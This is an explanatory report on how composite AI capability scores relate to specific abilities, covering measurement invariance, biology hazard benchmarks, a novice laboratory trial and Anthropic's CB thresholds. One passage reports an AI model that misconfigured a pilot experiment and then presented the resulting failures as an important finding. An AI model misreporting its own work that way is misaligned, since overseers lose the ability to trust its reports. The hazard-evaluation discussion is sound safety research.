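The post on Claudiness describes two possible explanations for why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variance. In the "deep" world, a single ability determines how well an AI model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise that ability, which improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers have to improve each one through unrelated work. They work on all of them because customers want AI models that can do many things.

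The deep world resembles Spearman's account of human intelligence. In the contingent world, the common cause is the developer's budget and ambitions, which are outside the AI model. A rich company can pay for more training data in every field than a poor one can. Their models' skills would then correlate even if training in one field never helped with another, so a table of benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

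There are past examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, was better than any human player but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they beat specialised systems at many language tasks. Epoch AI considers Claudiness a little evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on programming agents and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data may be stronger evidence, but a company that wants a better coding assistant might buy coding data even if the benefits spread widely to other skills.

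Epoch AI suggests testing AI models on unusual tasks they weren't trained for and checking whether the results still follow the general capability dimension. But outsiders don't know what was in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Tests that leading models do badly on also get more attention, which would make abilities look more separate than they are.

A video game provides a small example of such a test. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of its runs at the hardest level of Slay the Spire, a strategy game almost ten years old that AI models know a lot about. At the hardest level of the sequel, released in 2026, it won 35%. That level is easier than the original's, so the higher figure does not mean that the model plays the sequel better. The result does suggest that the model's skill was more than memorised advice about the original. But the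 two games are similar, and skill that carries over between them might not carry over to chemistry. A more direct experiment would train copies of the same model with and without data from one field and compare them in the others, so that only the training data differs.

In the deep world, hacking skill would rise with other skills, so a composite score would give fair warning of it. In the contingent world, hacking skill would rise when a developer invested in it or in a related skill such as programming, and the composite might barely change. The evidence so far fits a mixture of the two, in which skills transfer easily to similar tasks and less easily to distant ones.

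### Epoch AI's own work as a test

In October 2026, Epoch AI also tested six AI models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got one attempt, no human help and roughly the information a new employee would have. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the standards for the tasks on average. On every task, the work would still have needed revision or been rejected if a person had submitted it.

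The AI models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding, than at work that required judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models. An AI model could not make that mistake on a benchmark with fixed questions and a fixed set-up.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer AI models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. All six, including the two with the highest ECI scores, also fell short of the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees. A higher ECI score did not guarantee better work. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra scored three points higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on the index but only matched it on the tasks.

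Small studies like this are noisy. If the gap between two AI models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the average gap over 11 tasks would typically be off by about 7.5 points. So despite the tie in October, the real difference could be several points in either direction.

A model's performance at professional work can also vary a lot by field. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law, biology and chip design, but describes it as poor at software engineering. The overall ranking, like an ECI score, doesn't show that weakness.

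### Specialists and missing tests

Epoch AI warns that highly specialised AI models may get low ECI scores even if they are very capable in their own field. DeepSeek Coder 33B, a programming model from 2023, scores 95.6 in the September data, slightly below the 98.4 of Llama 2-7B, a general model about a fifth of its size. The margins of error overlap, but a reader couldn't tell from the two scores that one of the models was built to write code.

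The choice of benchmarks has a similar effect. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that its benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one benchmark into two would double its influence. The general index mostly leaves out cybersecurity. Epoch AI uses many hacking benchmarks only for a separate Cyber ECI, so a model could improve greatly on them without any change in its general score.

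Adding one hacking test to the general index would do little to reveal a model that is unusually good at hacking. Suppose an AI model has taken 40 benchmarks, all with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.25. It scores 50% on 39 of them, as a model with a capability of 150 would, and 99% on the hacking test, as a model at 170 would. Fitting the formula to all 40 scores gives a capability of 150.2. The extra 0.2 points equal about five days of ordinary progress, at 14 points a year. With only eight benchmarks, the result is 151.0. Models in the paper had about seven scores each on average, so a spike can affect the index more than the full list of benchmarks suggests, but one point is still well within the margin of error for the leading models.

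The ECI scores Muse Spark at 152.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 155.0, with overlapping margins of error. Like the Artificial Analysis index, it therefore gives little indication of the large gap between the two models on Cybench.

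## Whether a score means the same for people and for AI models

The ECI compares AI models only with one another, but developers and journalists also compare them with people, for example by reporting that a model has passed an exam for lawyers. Both comparisons require the test to relate to the underlying ability in the same way for every test-taker, a condition psychologists call measurement invariance. If it fails, two test-takers can have the same score and different abilities, even on a test with no random error.

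### What invariance requires

William Meredith gave a standard definition in 1993:

**F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)**

X is the test result, ξ (the Greek letter xi) is the ability, g is the group a test-taker belongs to, and F is the distribution of results. The equation means that once you know a test-taker's ability, knowing their group doesn't help you predict their result. Groups can still have different average scores on an invariant test if they differ in ability.

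Researchers usually check the condition in stages. For example, an exam question worth 10 marks might ask why a cell culture has become contaminated. A student's expected mark is the intercept plus the loading times the student's ability. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* explains that the intercept is the average mark of someone with average ability. The loading is expressed here in marks per standard deviation of ability. Suppose one group of students learned virology in a laboratory and another learned it mostly from past exam papers.

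The two groups have the same structure (configural invariance) if the question reflects knowledge of virology in both. If the second group is only recalling a printed answer, the question measures their memory instead, and comparing the groups makes no sense. The groups have the same loadings (metric invariance) if an extra standard deviation of ability adds the same number of marks in each. According to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, researchers can then compare how the ability relates to other things in each group, but they can't yet be sure that both groups are on the same scale.

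Comparing average scores also requires the two groups to have the same intercepts (scalar invariance), so that a student of average ability has the same expected mark in either group, say five. If studying past papers raises the second group's intercept to seven, an average student there is expected to get the same mark as a laboratory-trained student one standard deviation above average. The question still ranks students correctly within each group, but a comparison between groups is wrong by one standard deviation. Meredith's full condition also requires the residuals to have the same spread in both groups.

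### Rising IQ scores

Average IQ scores in many countries rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, a trend called the Flynn effect after the political scientist James Flynn. Flynn calculated that American children gained about 24 points between 1947 and 2002 on Similarities, a Wechsler subtest that asks what two things have in common, but only about 2 points on arithmetic.

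A rise in general ability alone could not have produced the gains on both Similarities and arithmetic, because it should raise each subtest score in proportion to that subtest's loading on the general factor. If both loadings were 0.75, the general factor would have to have risen by 2.1 standard deviations to explain the gain on Similarities and by 0.2 to explain the gain in arithmetic.

*Are intelligence tests measurement invariant over time?* (Wicherts, Dolan and colleagues, 2004) compared generations on five intelligence tests, with data from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia. The tests were not invariant. The intercepts of some subtests had changed, so people with the same level of the common factors scored differently depending on when they took the test. The gains therefore can't be attributed entirely to the abilities that the tests are meant to measure. Later generations may have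 become much better at particular kinds of abstract question, and perhaps somewhat better in general, but the rise in the total score doesn't show how much of each.

### The same exam mark for a student and an AI model

A student who passes a virology exam usually has some related practical skills, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong or working out which step of a procedure failed. Even if the exam tests none of these, the mark is evidence of them, because students learn theory and practice in the same years, often from the same teachers. An AI model with the same mark learned from text and may lack the practical knowledge. Since a language model can't do the physical work itself, the relevant skill is guiding somebody through an experiment that is going badly. The exam score could overstate this skill, or understate it if the model does poorly on the exam's format but is good at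 giving that kind of help.

*Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) describes how tests for people and benchmarks for AI models are designed differently. Designers of human tests try to show that the ability being tested causes the answers, by ruling out other explanations. Designers of AI benchmarks mostly rely on a very large number of questions, which is practical because AI models don't get tired. More questions reduce random error, but an ability such as mathematical reasoning has endless applications, so even a huge set of questions can systematically miss part of it.

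A high score can also come from a shortcut. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) describes how LLaMA2-70B, an older model from Meta, seemed to do well on a test of reasoning about what other people know. When researchers varied the test so that the right answer changed, the model still answered that the person didn't know. Someone who got the original questions right would very probably have got the new versions right too.

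### The case against human tests

In *Position* (2026, first posted in 2025), Sühr, Dorner and colleagues argue that researchers should stop giving human tests to AI models and develop tests for AI instead. They compare the practice to attaching a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. In their view, a human test is calibrated on a particular population, and its scores have no established meaning outside that population until someone rechecks the loadings.

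Sühr and colleagues' main evidence comes from a personality test. In a sample of 470 people, the statement "I am someone who is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness accounted for 36% of the variance in answers. When they gave the whole test to GPT-4 100 times, the loading was 0.25, and open-mindedness accounted for only 6% of the variance.

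This evidence is weaker than it looks because all 100 runs came from one AI model. They differ because of randomness in how the model generates text, whereas the 470 people have different personalities. Sühr and colleagues also had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because the answers never varied. They acknowledge that treating one model as a population is disputable, but add that other set-ups, such as telling the model to play different characters, did not produce invariance either.

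Their point about averages is stronger. Human averages on this test are close to the middle of its five-point scale, and about half the statements are reversed, so that agreeing with them lowers the score. An AI model that answered 4 to everything would score 4 on the ordinary statements and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of about 3, close to the human average. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites results showing a similar pattern. Scores on ordinary and reversed statements had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82 in people, as they should, but +0.61 to +0.81 in language models. The models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, which is a failure at the first level, the structure itself.

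Unlike questionnaires about personality and values, tests of ability have right answers, and a model that agreed with everything would fail a chemistry exam. For tests of ability, Sühr and colleagues offer an argument but no comparable experiment. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so a given gain in accuracy on law raises a simple average almost six times as much as the same gain on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's score by training it on law, but it would be absurd to say that its general intelligence had gone up. In terms of invariance, the training raises the intercepts of the law questions for that model alone.

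### Checking predictions directly

A score can still be useful if it doesn't mean the same thing for people and for AI models. A regulator using virology marks only needs to know that AI models with higher marks give people more help in the laboratory, and researchers can test that on AI models alone. Shalizi accepted much the same point about IQ. Human surveys also often fail to meet the standard of invariance. *GYROval* notes that an established index of people's values is not invariant across countries, and that its creator, Christian Welzel, rejects strict invariance as a requirement.

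The ADeLe Team, a group of AI evaluation researchers, focuses on predicting which tasks an AI model will get right. It defines 18 abilities in advance, such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences, and rates how much of each ability a task demands. It then estimates each model's abilities from its results and compares them with the demands of a task to predict success. Across 15 AI models, the predictions ranked a task the model got right above one it got wrong 82% of the time on average for new questions from familiar kinds of task, and 80% for kinds of task left out of the analysis. Guessing would achieve 50%. But all of the tasks came from benchmarks, and the AI models date from before March 2025, when the team first posted its results.

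A test designed for AI models can still fail to predict what they do. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote a personality questionnaire specifically for AI models, as Sühr and colleagues recommend, and gave it to 25 of them. It passed the usual reliability checks, with values of at least 0.93 for all five factors. But when 151 people rated how the same models behaved in ordinary conversations, the average correlation between their ratings and the models' descriptions of themselves was only 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for verbosity.

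Direct checks require outcome data, which are scarce and expensive to collect for dangerous capabilities. The checks also go out of date. If a developer trains its next model on exam-style questions, the model's marks may rise like a coached student's, with no change in the help it gives, and last year's formula will then overestimate the danger. Training on laboratory records could make the formula underestimate it. Anyone who uses an old formula for a new model is assuming that the relationship between marks and danger has stayed the same, which is much the same problem as invariance between generations.

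### People and AI models on four scales

In September 2026 the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab published an index that puts people and AI models on the same scales. The lab had first tried adding people to a version of the ECI, but that worked badly. Most people do almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and score near chance on difficult science questions, while many AI models do the reverse, and no single ranking can fit both patterns.

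The new version gives every test-taker four abilities, and each benchmark has a loading on each ability:

**predicted score = guessing rate + (1 − guessing rate) × S(Σ loading × ability − difficulty)**

S is an S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI, and Σ means adding up over the four abilities. The lab used a Bayesian method, which estimates a range of plausible values for each ability instead of one best value. People enter as nine tiers, including average people, "skilled generalists" (such as people with doctorates in other fields), experts, and committees of experts. The lab named the four axes after the benchmarks that depend most purely on each:

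| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Leading AI models in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, parts of WMDP | Probably above every human tier |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index (long tasks) | About level with skilled generalists |
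| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ (older question sets) | Below people, but untested |

On GPQA Diamond, for example, the best AI model scored 95% and experts in the relevant field scored 81%. Every AI model since 2023 scores above the human tiers on the science axis, and the lab takes this as a sign that these benchmarks reward broad recall more than the ability to do science. The virology exam has the same problem. Four axes handle structure better than one does, but the statistical model still uses the same loadings and difficulties for people and AI models. It assumes the rest of measurement invariance without testing it.

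The result for puzzles has a different weakness, which is that the lab's list of human scores includes no experts on ARC-AGI or ARC-AGI-2. The experts' position on that axis therefore depends heavily on the method's assumption that experts are at least as good as skilled generalists at everything. The lab also expects the result to change soon, because leading AI models will reach the experts' level on that axis by spring 2027 if the recent trend continues.

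The analysis needed strong assumptions because only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each test-taker. Without those assumptions, repeated runs produced two different sets of axes. The lab therefore fixed the order of many of the human tiers and nudged the analysis to rate each new AI model in a series above the one before. All ten runs then agreed on the axes, but four placed the human tiers differently from the other six and fitted the data equally well. In those four runs, leading AI models were still below average people at puzzles and close to passing every human tier at long tasks. Whether AI models had overtaken the average person at puzzles therefore depended on which solution was chosen.

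The formula also lets a strong skill make up for a weak one, because it adds the abilities before applying the curve. Suppose a task has a loading of 1 on scientific knowledge and 1 on agentic capabilities, a difficulty of 2 and no chance of guessing correctly. An AI model with 2 on both abilities has a predicted score of 88%, and so does a model with 4 on knowledge and 0 on agentic capabilities. If the task required both abilities, a suitable formula would apply a separate curve to each and multiply the results. With a difficulty of 1 on each curve, the first model would score 53% and the second 26%.

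The lab tried a version that multiplies skills instead of adding them, but the calculation did not converge, meaning it never settled on an answer. A compromise between adding and multiplying converged only under heavy constraints and predicted scores less well. With so little data, these results are not good evidence that skills compensate for one another. Like a simple average, an index that adds skills will overrate uneven AI models at tasks in which every step has to work.

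### Families and generations of AI models

Comparisons between AI models also need invariance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* holds that comparing trait levels across AI models with different designs is as demanding as comparing AI models with people, and that it requires more than equal loadings. Hardly anyone has tested ability benchmarks for invariance across AI models.

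Contreras came closest to a test between families, but studied personality rather than ability. When Contreras left out each of the 17 developers in turn, 90% to 100% of the statements stayed with their original factor. However, the pattern of loadings for verbosity changed a good deal without OpenAI's four models. These results are evidence about structure, not about whether the intercepts are equal. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) allows families to differ in how their performance grows with scale, which should improve forecasts, but it doesn't test whether a benchmark measures the same ability in each family.

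*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) examines whether the kind of statistical model behind the ECI carries over between benchmarks in different languages, but it does not compare model families. Epoch AI's prediction errors give an indirect hint that families differ, because Claude and Gemini models beat their predicted scores in different fields, as they would if the intercepts differed between families.

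Krakauer suggests that the structure itself might change between generations of models, although the evidence is thin. The ADeLe Team gives a reason to expect this change. Factor analysis detects only abilities that differ between test-takers, so an ability that nearly every model lacks in one generation and nearly every model has in the next will not appear as a factor in either. A dangerous skill could therefore go from absent to universal within a few years without ever appearing as a separate factor.

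The main obstacle to a proper test is the small number of AI models. Federiakin notes that psychometric methods need many test-takers, and a developer may have only a handful of current models. Suppose two developers have five models each, all with the same general ability, and scores on a hacking test have a correlation of 0.9 with that ability. Even if the models were independent, one developer's average hacking score would have to be about 0.6 standard deviations higher for the difference to be statistically significant. A real advantage of half a standard deviation would usually go undetected. Yet if the danger threshold were one standard deviation above the mean, that advantage would raise the chance that a model of average general ability crosses it from about 1% to about 13%.

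## Biology: from general scores to hazard tests to laboratory work

Researchers have come closest to following the whole chain from a composite score to real harm in biology. Some have compared composites with tests of hazardous knowledge. Others have given beginners in a laboratory access to AI models and counted how many completed the work. Among AI models from 2024 and earlier, the composite predicted hazardous knowledge well. But in the laboratory, AI models that did very well on written biology tests made little measurable difference to what beginners achieved.

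### From a general score to hazardous knowledge

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, made the first systematic comparison of general scores with safety benchmarks. They checked many safety benchmarks, including WMDP, to see whether each measured anything other than general ability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks, standardised them and took the first principal component, which accounted for 71% of the variance. Each model's position on that component was its general score.

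They then calculated the rank correlation between the general score and each of the three parts of WMDP. The paper reports negative correlations because it counts a low WMDP score as safe. The table reverses the sign, so a positive correlation means AI models with higher general scores tended to have more hazardous knowledge. The last column repeats the earlier calculation for an AI model with an average general score and a danger threshold one standard deviation above the mean.

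| Part of WMDP | Correlation with general score | Correlation with training compute | Chance that an average AI model crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 | 1.9% |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 | 4.4% |
| Cybersecurity | 0.860 | 0.857 | 2.5% |

The general score did not include WMDP, so overlap does not inflate these correlations, whereas it does inflate Epoch AI's median of 0.90. The biology test correlated more strongly with the general score than MMLU did (0.83), even though MMLU was one of the 12 benchmarks used to calculate it. For these AI models, scores on hazardous biology seem to have risen along with scores in other exam subjects.

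One reason for caution is that the models ranged from 0.5 billion to 180 billion parameters, and a model too small to answer ordinary exam questions will also fail questions about pathogens. Scale alone might explain the whole result. Among the 21 chat models for which Ren and colleagues could estimate training compute, compute predicted the biology score slightly better than the general score did. Compute and the general score were also closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.965 among base models, which developers have not yet tuned for conversation, and a similarly strong correlation among chat models.

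A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures would go together among AI models trained with the same compute:

**partial correlation = (r₁₂ − r₁₃r₂₃) / √((1 − r₁₃²)(1 − r₂₃²))**

The general score correlates with the biology score at 0.875 and with compute at 0.965, and the biology score correlates with compute at 0.911. After controlling for compute, the correlation between the general and biology scores is about zero. This estimate is fragile because the three correlations come from slightly different sets of AI models. If the general score and compute correlated at 0.90 instead of 0.965, the estimate would be 0.31. Both results are far below 0.875, so the general score may be of little use for telling which of two AI models trained with the same amount of compute knows more dangerous biology.

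The shared multiple-choice format is another reason for caution. Eight of the 12 general benchmarks are multiple-choice, like WMDP, and their correlation with the general score averaged 0.87. The other four, in which the AI model produces its own answer, averaged 0.76, and the mathematics benchmark MATH reached only 0.62. The eight also dominate the general score because there are more of them, so the difference does not prove that answering multiple-choice questions is a separate skill. But a test of how well a model guides someone through an experiment might well have correlated less strongly with this general score than WMDP did.

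The sample is also old, with its strongest models dating from spring 2024, and it leaves out GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. Removing hazardous material from the training data could lower a model's WMDP score while barely changing its composite score, but this sample can't show whether it does.

### Comparing close rivals

Developers and regulators mostly need to compare a few leading AI models with similar composites, and range restriction makes the correlation weaker for such a group. The one-factor equation shows by how much. If r is the correlation in the whole group, the residual has a variance of 1 − r². Suppose the standard deviation of the general scores shrinks to a fraction u of its original size. The part of the hazard score that the general score predicts then has a variance of r²u², while the residual's variance stays the same. The new correlation is:

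**restricted correlation = ru / √(r²u² + 1 − r²)**

For biology, r is 0.875. If u is 0.3, the numerator is 0.263 and the denominator is √(0.069 + 0.234), or 0.551, so the correlation falls to about 0.48. The general score would then account for 23% of the variance in hazardous knowledge instead of 77%. The same restriction would reduce the correlation to 0.38 for chemistry and 0.45 for cybersecurity.

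A value of 0.3 is realistic. In Ren and colleagues' list, the general scores of the seven strongest chat models have a standard deviation about 0.3 times that of all 26. But seven models are too few to check the prediction, because a correlation among seven has to reach about 0.75 to be statistically significant.

The formula assumes a straight-line relationship and residuals with constant spread. The published figures are rank correlations, but if scores are normally distributed, the ordinary correlation for biology would be only about 0.01 higher. A ceiling on the hazard test would matter much more, because it would push the test's correlation with any composite towards zero even if the AI models' real knowledge differed. Scores on WMDP-Cyber may already have reached such a ceiling.

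A composite score can therefore still show that this year's leading AI models probably all have more knowledge of hazardous biology than those of 2023, but it is much less useful for identifying which of this year's leaders has the most.

### What the biology tests leave out

WMDP tests whether an AI model knows facts related to building weapons. LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test come closer to laboratory work. LAB-Bench covers research tasks such as correcting a written procedure or planning how to join pieces of DNA. The Virology Capabilities Test concentrates on working out why a virology experiment has failed and what to do about it.

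Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that by 2025, leading AI models were outperforming experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. They point out, however, that LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test consist of short tasks on a screen. Neither tests manual skill or the tacit knowledge people acquire by doing something or watching someone else do it.

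Both tests also use questions that experts wrote in technical language. An expert who consults an AI model can ask a precise question and will often notice a wrong answer, while a beginner may not be able to do either. A score can therefore accurately measure what the model knows and still overstate how much the model would help a beginner.

### A trial with 153 beginners

Hong and colleagues measured that help directly in the summer of 2025, in the laboratory trial that CSIS cites. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The trial lasted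 eight weeks, with 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

The five tasks imitated the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. Participants first practised measuring small volumes of liquid. They then tried to grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce the virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main outcome, registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

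| Outcome | With AI models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

Only four people with AI models and five without them completed all three central tasks. The result for growing cells favors the use of AI models more, but it is not conclusive. The P values come from one-sided tests, which check only for a benefit and so reach significance more easily than two-sided tests. The difference was still significant only after the researchers excluded 25 people who had dropped out or missed too many sessions, and it was one of several comparisons.

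Other results also favoured the AI group. People with access to the models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and a larger share of the AI group completed each step except the final one in assembling DNA. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated that access to AI models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Access could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success, left it unchanged or more than doubled it.

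The trial could easily have missed a real benefit in the main outcome. The researchers had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the central tasks, while subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%, respectively. Because so few people in either group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the internet group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the 2.25 implied by the forecasts. The result is good evidence that AI models from mid-2025 did not enable most beginners to do this work in eight weeks, but weak evidence that they gave no help.

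The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt, because Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task and did not require participants to combine the tasks into one continuous project. Other factors may have limited how much the AI models helped. Participants could use the models only during sessions, after four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for analysis. But participants who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, so heavier use alone would probably not have changed the result.

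The AI models in the trial are also far behind the current ones. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and received GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. On the ECI, the leading models of October 2026 were 19 points ahead of GPT-5. Nobody can convert those 19 points into an expected number of successful beginners, because the trial did not compare models with different general scores.

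### The steps that hold a beginner back

Beginners have gained much more from AI models when writing plans. In the protocol-writing study that CSIS cites, a leading AI model multiplied the odds of success by 4.7. If 10% of people could write a feasible protocol with the internet alone, the model would raise that to 34%.

Laboratory work requires every step to succeed, so a gain at one step can barely change the final success rate. In the internet group, 42 of the 76 people succeeded at growing cells, and only five of those 42 (12%) also completed the other two central tasks. Suppose AI models raise the success rate for growing cells from 55% to 69%, and the additional people who succeed complete the other two tasks at the same 12% rate. The share who complete all three tasks then rises from 6.6% to 8.2%, a difference far too small for a trial of this size to detect. Even if AI models enabled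 everyone to grow cells successfully, the share would rise only to 12%.

The trial only partly supports the common explanation that AI models have plenty of knowledge and beginners are held back by their lack of practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do things. But growing cells was much easier than experts had expected. They had thought it would be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge. Success rates were particularly low for assembling DNA and producing the virus.

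When participants were assembling DNA, the AI models' mistakes held them back. The models had to analyse sequences and recommend particular pieces of DNA and other materials, and they often got these wrong. People with AI models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but they asked for the right materials at about the same rate. So an AI model can beat experts on a set of biology questions and still be unreliable at knowledge work that a project depends on.

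Because one weak step can hold back the whole process, progress could also be sudden. If 69% of people grew cells and a newer AI model helped half of them complete the other two tasks, 34% would complete all three, about five times the rate in the internet group. Hong and colleagues note that some newer systems built for biology already make significantly fewer errors in analysing sequences. Such an improvement might raise a composite score very little, since few of its benchmarks depend on that skill.

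The participants' own general ability also made a difference. In the internet group, people with higher scores on a test of nonverbal reasoning were more likely to succeed at growing cells. The estimated association was almost as strong in the AI group but was not statistically significant. The researchers found no sign that AI models helped people with low reasoning scores more than those with high scores, but the trial was too small to rule this out.

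### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

A developer can hardly repeat such a trial for every release. Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and announced Claude Mythos 5.2 less than seven weeks later, a shorter period than the trial took. Anthropic instead uses a range of tests and exercises to judge each model against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could, in Anthropic's words, "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background" make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons.

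The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds depend on different parts of an AI model's uneven skills. To reach CB-1, the model has to be better than a beginner at the steps where the beginner is weak. CB-2 requires it to take an expert's place, so a single serious weakness can keep it below that threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treats the AI model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Its results in this area were only modestly different from those of Claude Mythos 5.1, and it had not improved on several weaknesses that had kept the earlier AI model below CB-2. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored three points higher on the ECI than Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying AI model with different safeguards. The ECI score therefore rose slightly, within the margin of error,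 without an improvement in the skills that decided the CB-2 judgement.

Anthropic also judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main evidence, an exercise in which 32 people worked with the model on one of two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare-earth elements. Of these participants, 27 said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5.

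No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Claude Mythos 5.2 was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but it cited papers that were only superficially relevant and overestimated how new its ideas were. The estimated time saved nearly doubled from one model to the next, but poor judgement remained a problem.

The participants' statements deserve some caution, because people may misjudge how they would have done without help. In the laboratory trial, the internet group became more confident over the weeks that AI models would have helped them, while the group that had AI models became less confident that the models were helping. The graders' estimate of 15 days also deserves caution, because it is a judgement about work that nobody did.

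Mowshowitz agrees that Claude Mythos 5.2 is probably below CB-2, but objects that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have put it above. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden improvement. The essay *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the earlier decision depended heavily on exercises that need a lot of human work. According to the essay, the newest known automated test for CB-2 dated from May 2026. Anthropic also updated its threshold for novel weapons in August, according to its *Risk Report* (2026), so judgements from before and after that month may not be strictly comparable.

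An AI model below the CB-2 threshold can still be dangerous without safeguards. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be below the threshold, but called that decision "much less clear" than for earlier models and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. A team with its own experts can supply the judgement the model lacks, and would benefit immediately from its strongest skills.

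*Do AI Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels* proposes adding warning levels between CB-1 and CB-2, based on which bottlenecks an AI model reduces. This would suit the laboratory trial, where fixing one weak step could matter more than a broad improvement in knowledge. Evaluators would need to test each step separately and know which steps really hold people back. Some experts misjudged one of those steps, growing cells, which was less difficult than they expected.

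Anthropic has sometimes acted before it had firm evidence of danger. It released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. The laboratory trial, which included Claude Opus 4, later found no significant benefit in its main outcome. But the trial also could not rule out a doubling of the success rate, so it does not show that the precaution was unnecessary.

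Safeguards also change how much help people can get from an AI model without changing its underlying ability. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while organisations must apply to use Mythos 5.2 for biomedical research. A composite built from ordinary benchmarks would hardly distinguish the two. Higher general scores don't necessarily bring stronger resistance to misuse either. Among the chat models that Ren and colleagues studied, those with higher general scores tended to be somewhat worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals (correlations ranged from −0.28 to −0.43).

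## Claude Mythos Preview and the jump in hacking ability

An AI model needs a person to do laboratory work in biology, but it can carry out most of a cyberattack by itself, so a sudden gain in hacking skill can quickly become dangerous. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced such a gain in a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, and decided not to release the model to the public. Whether a composite score could have been used to predict the gain depends on whether the model's other skills had improved as much.

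### What Anthropic claimed

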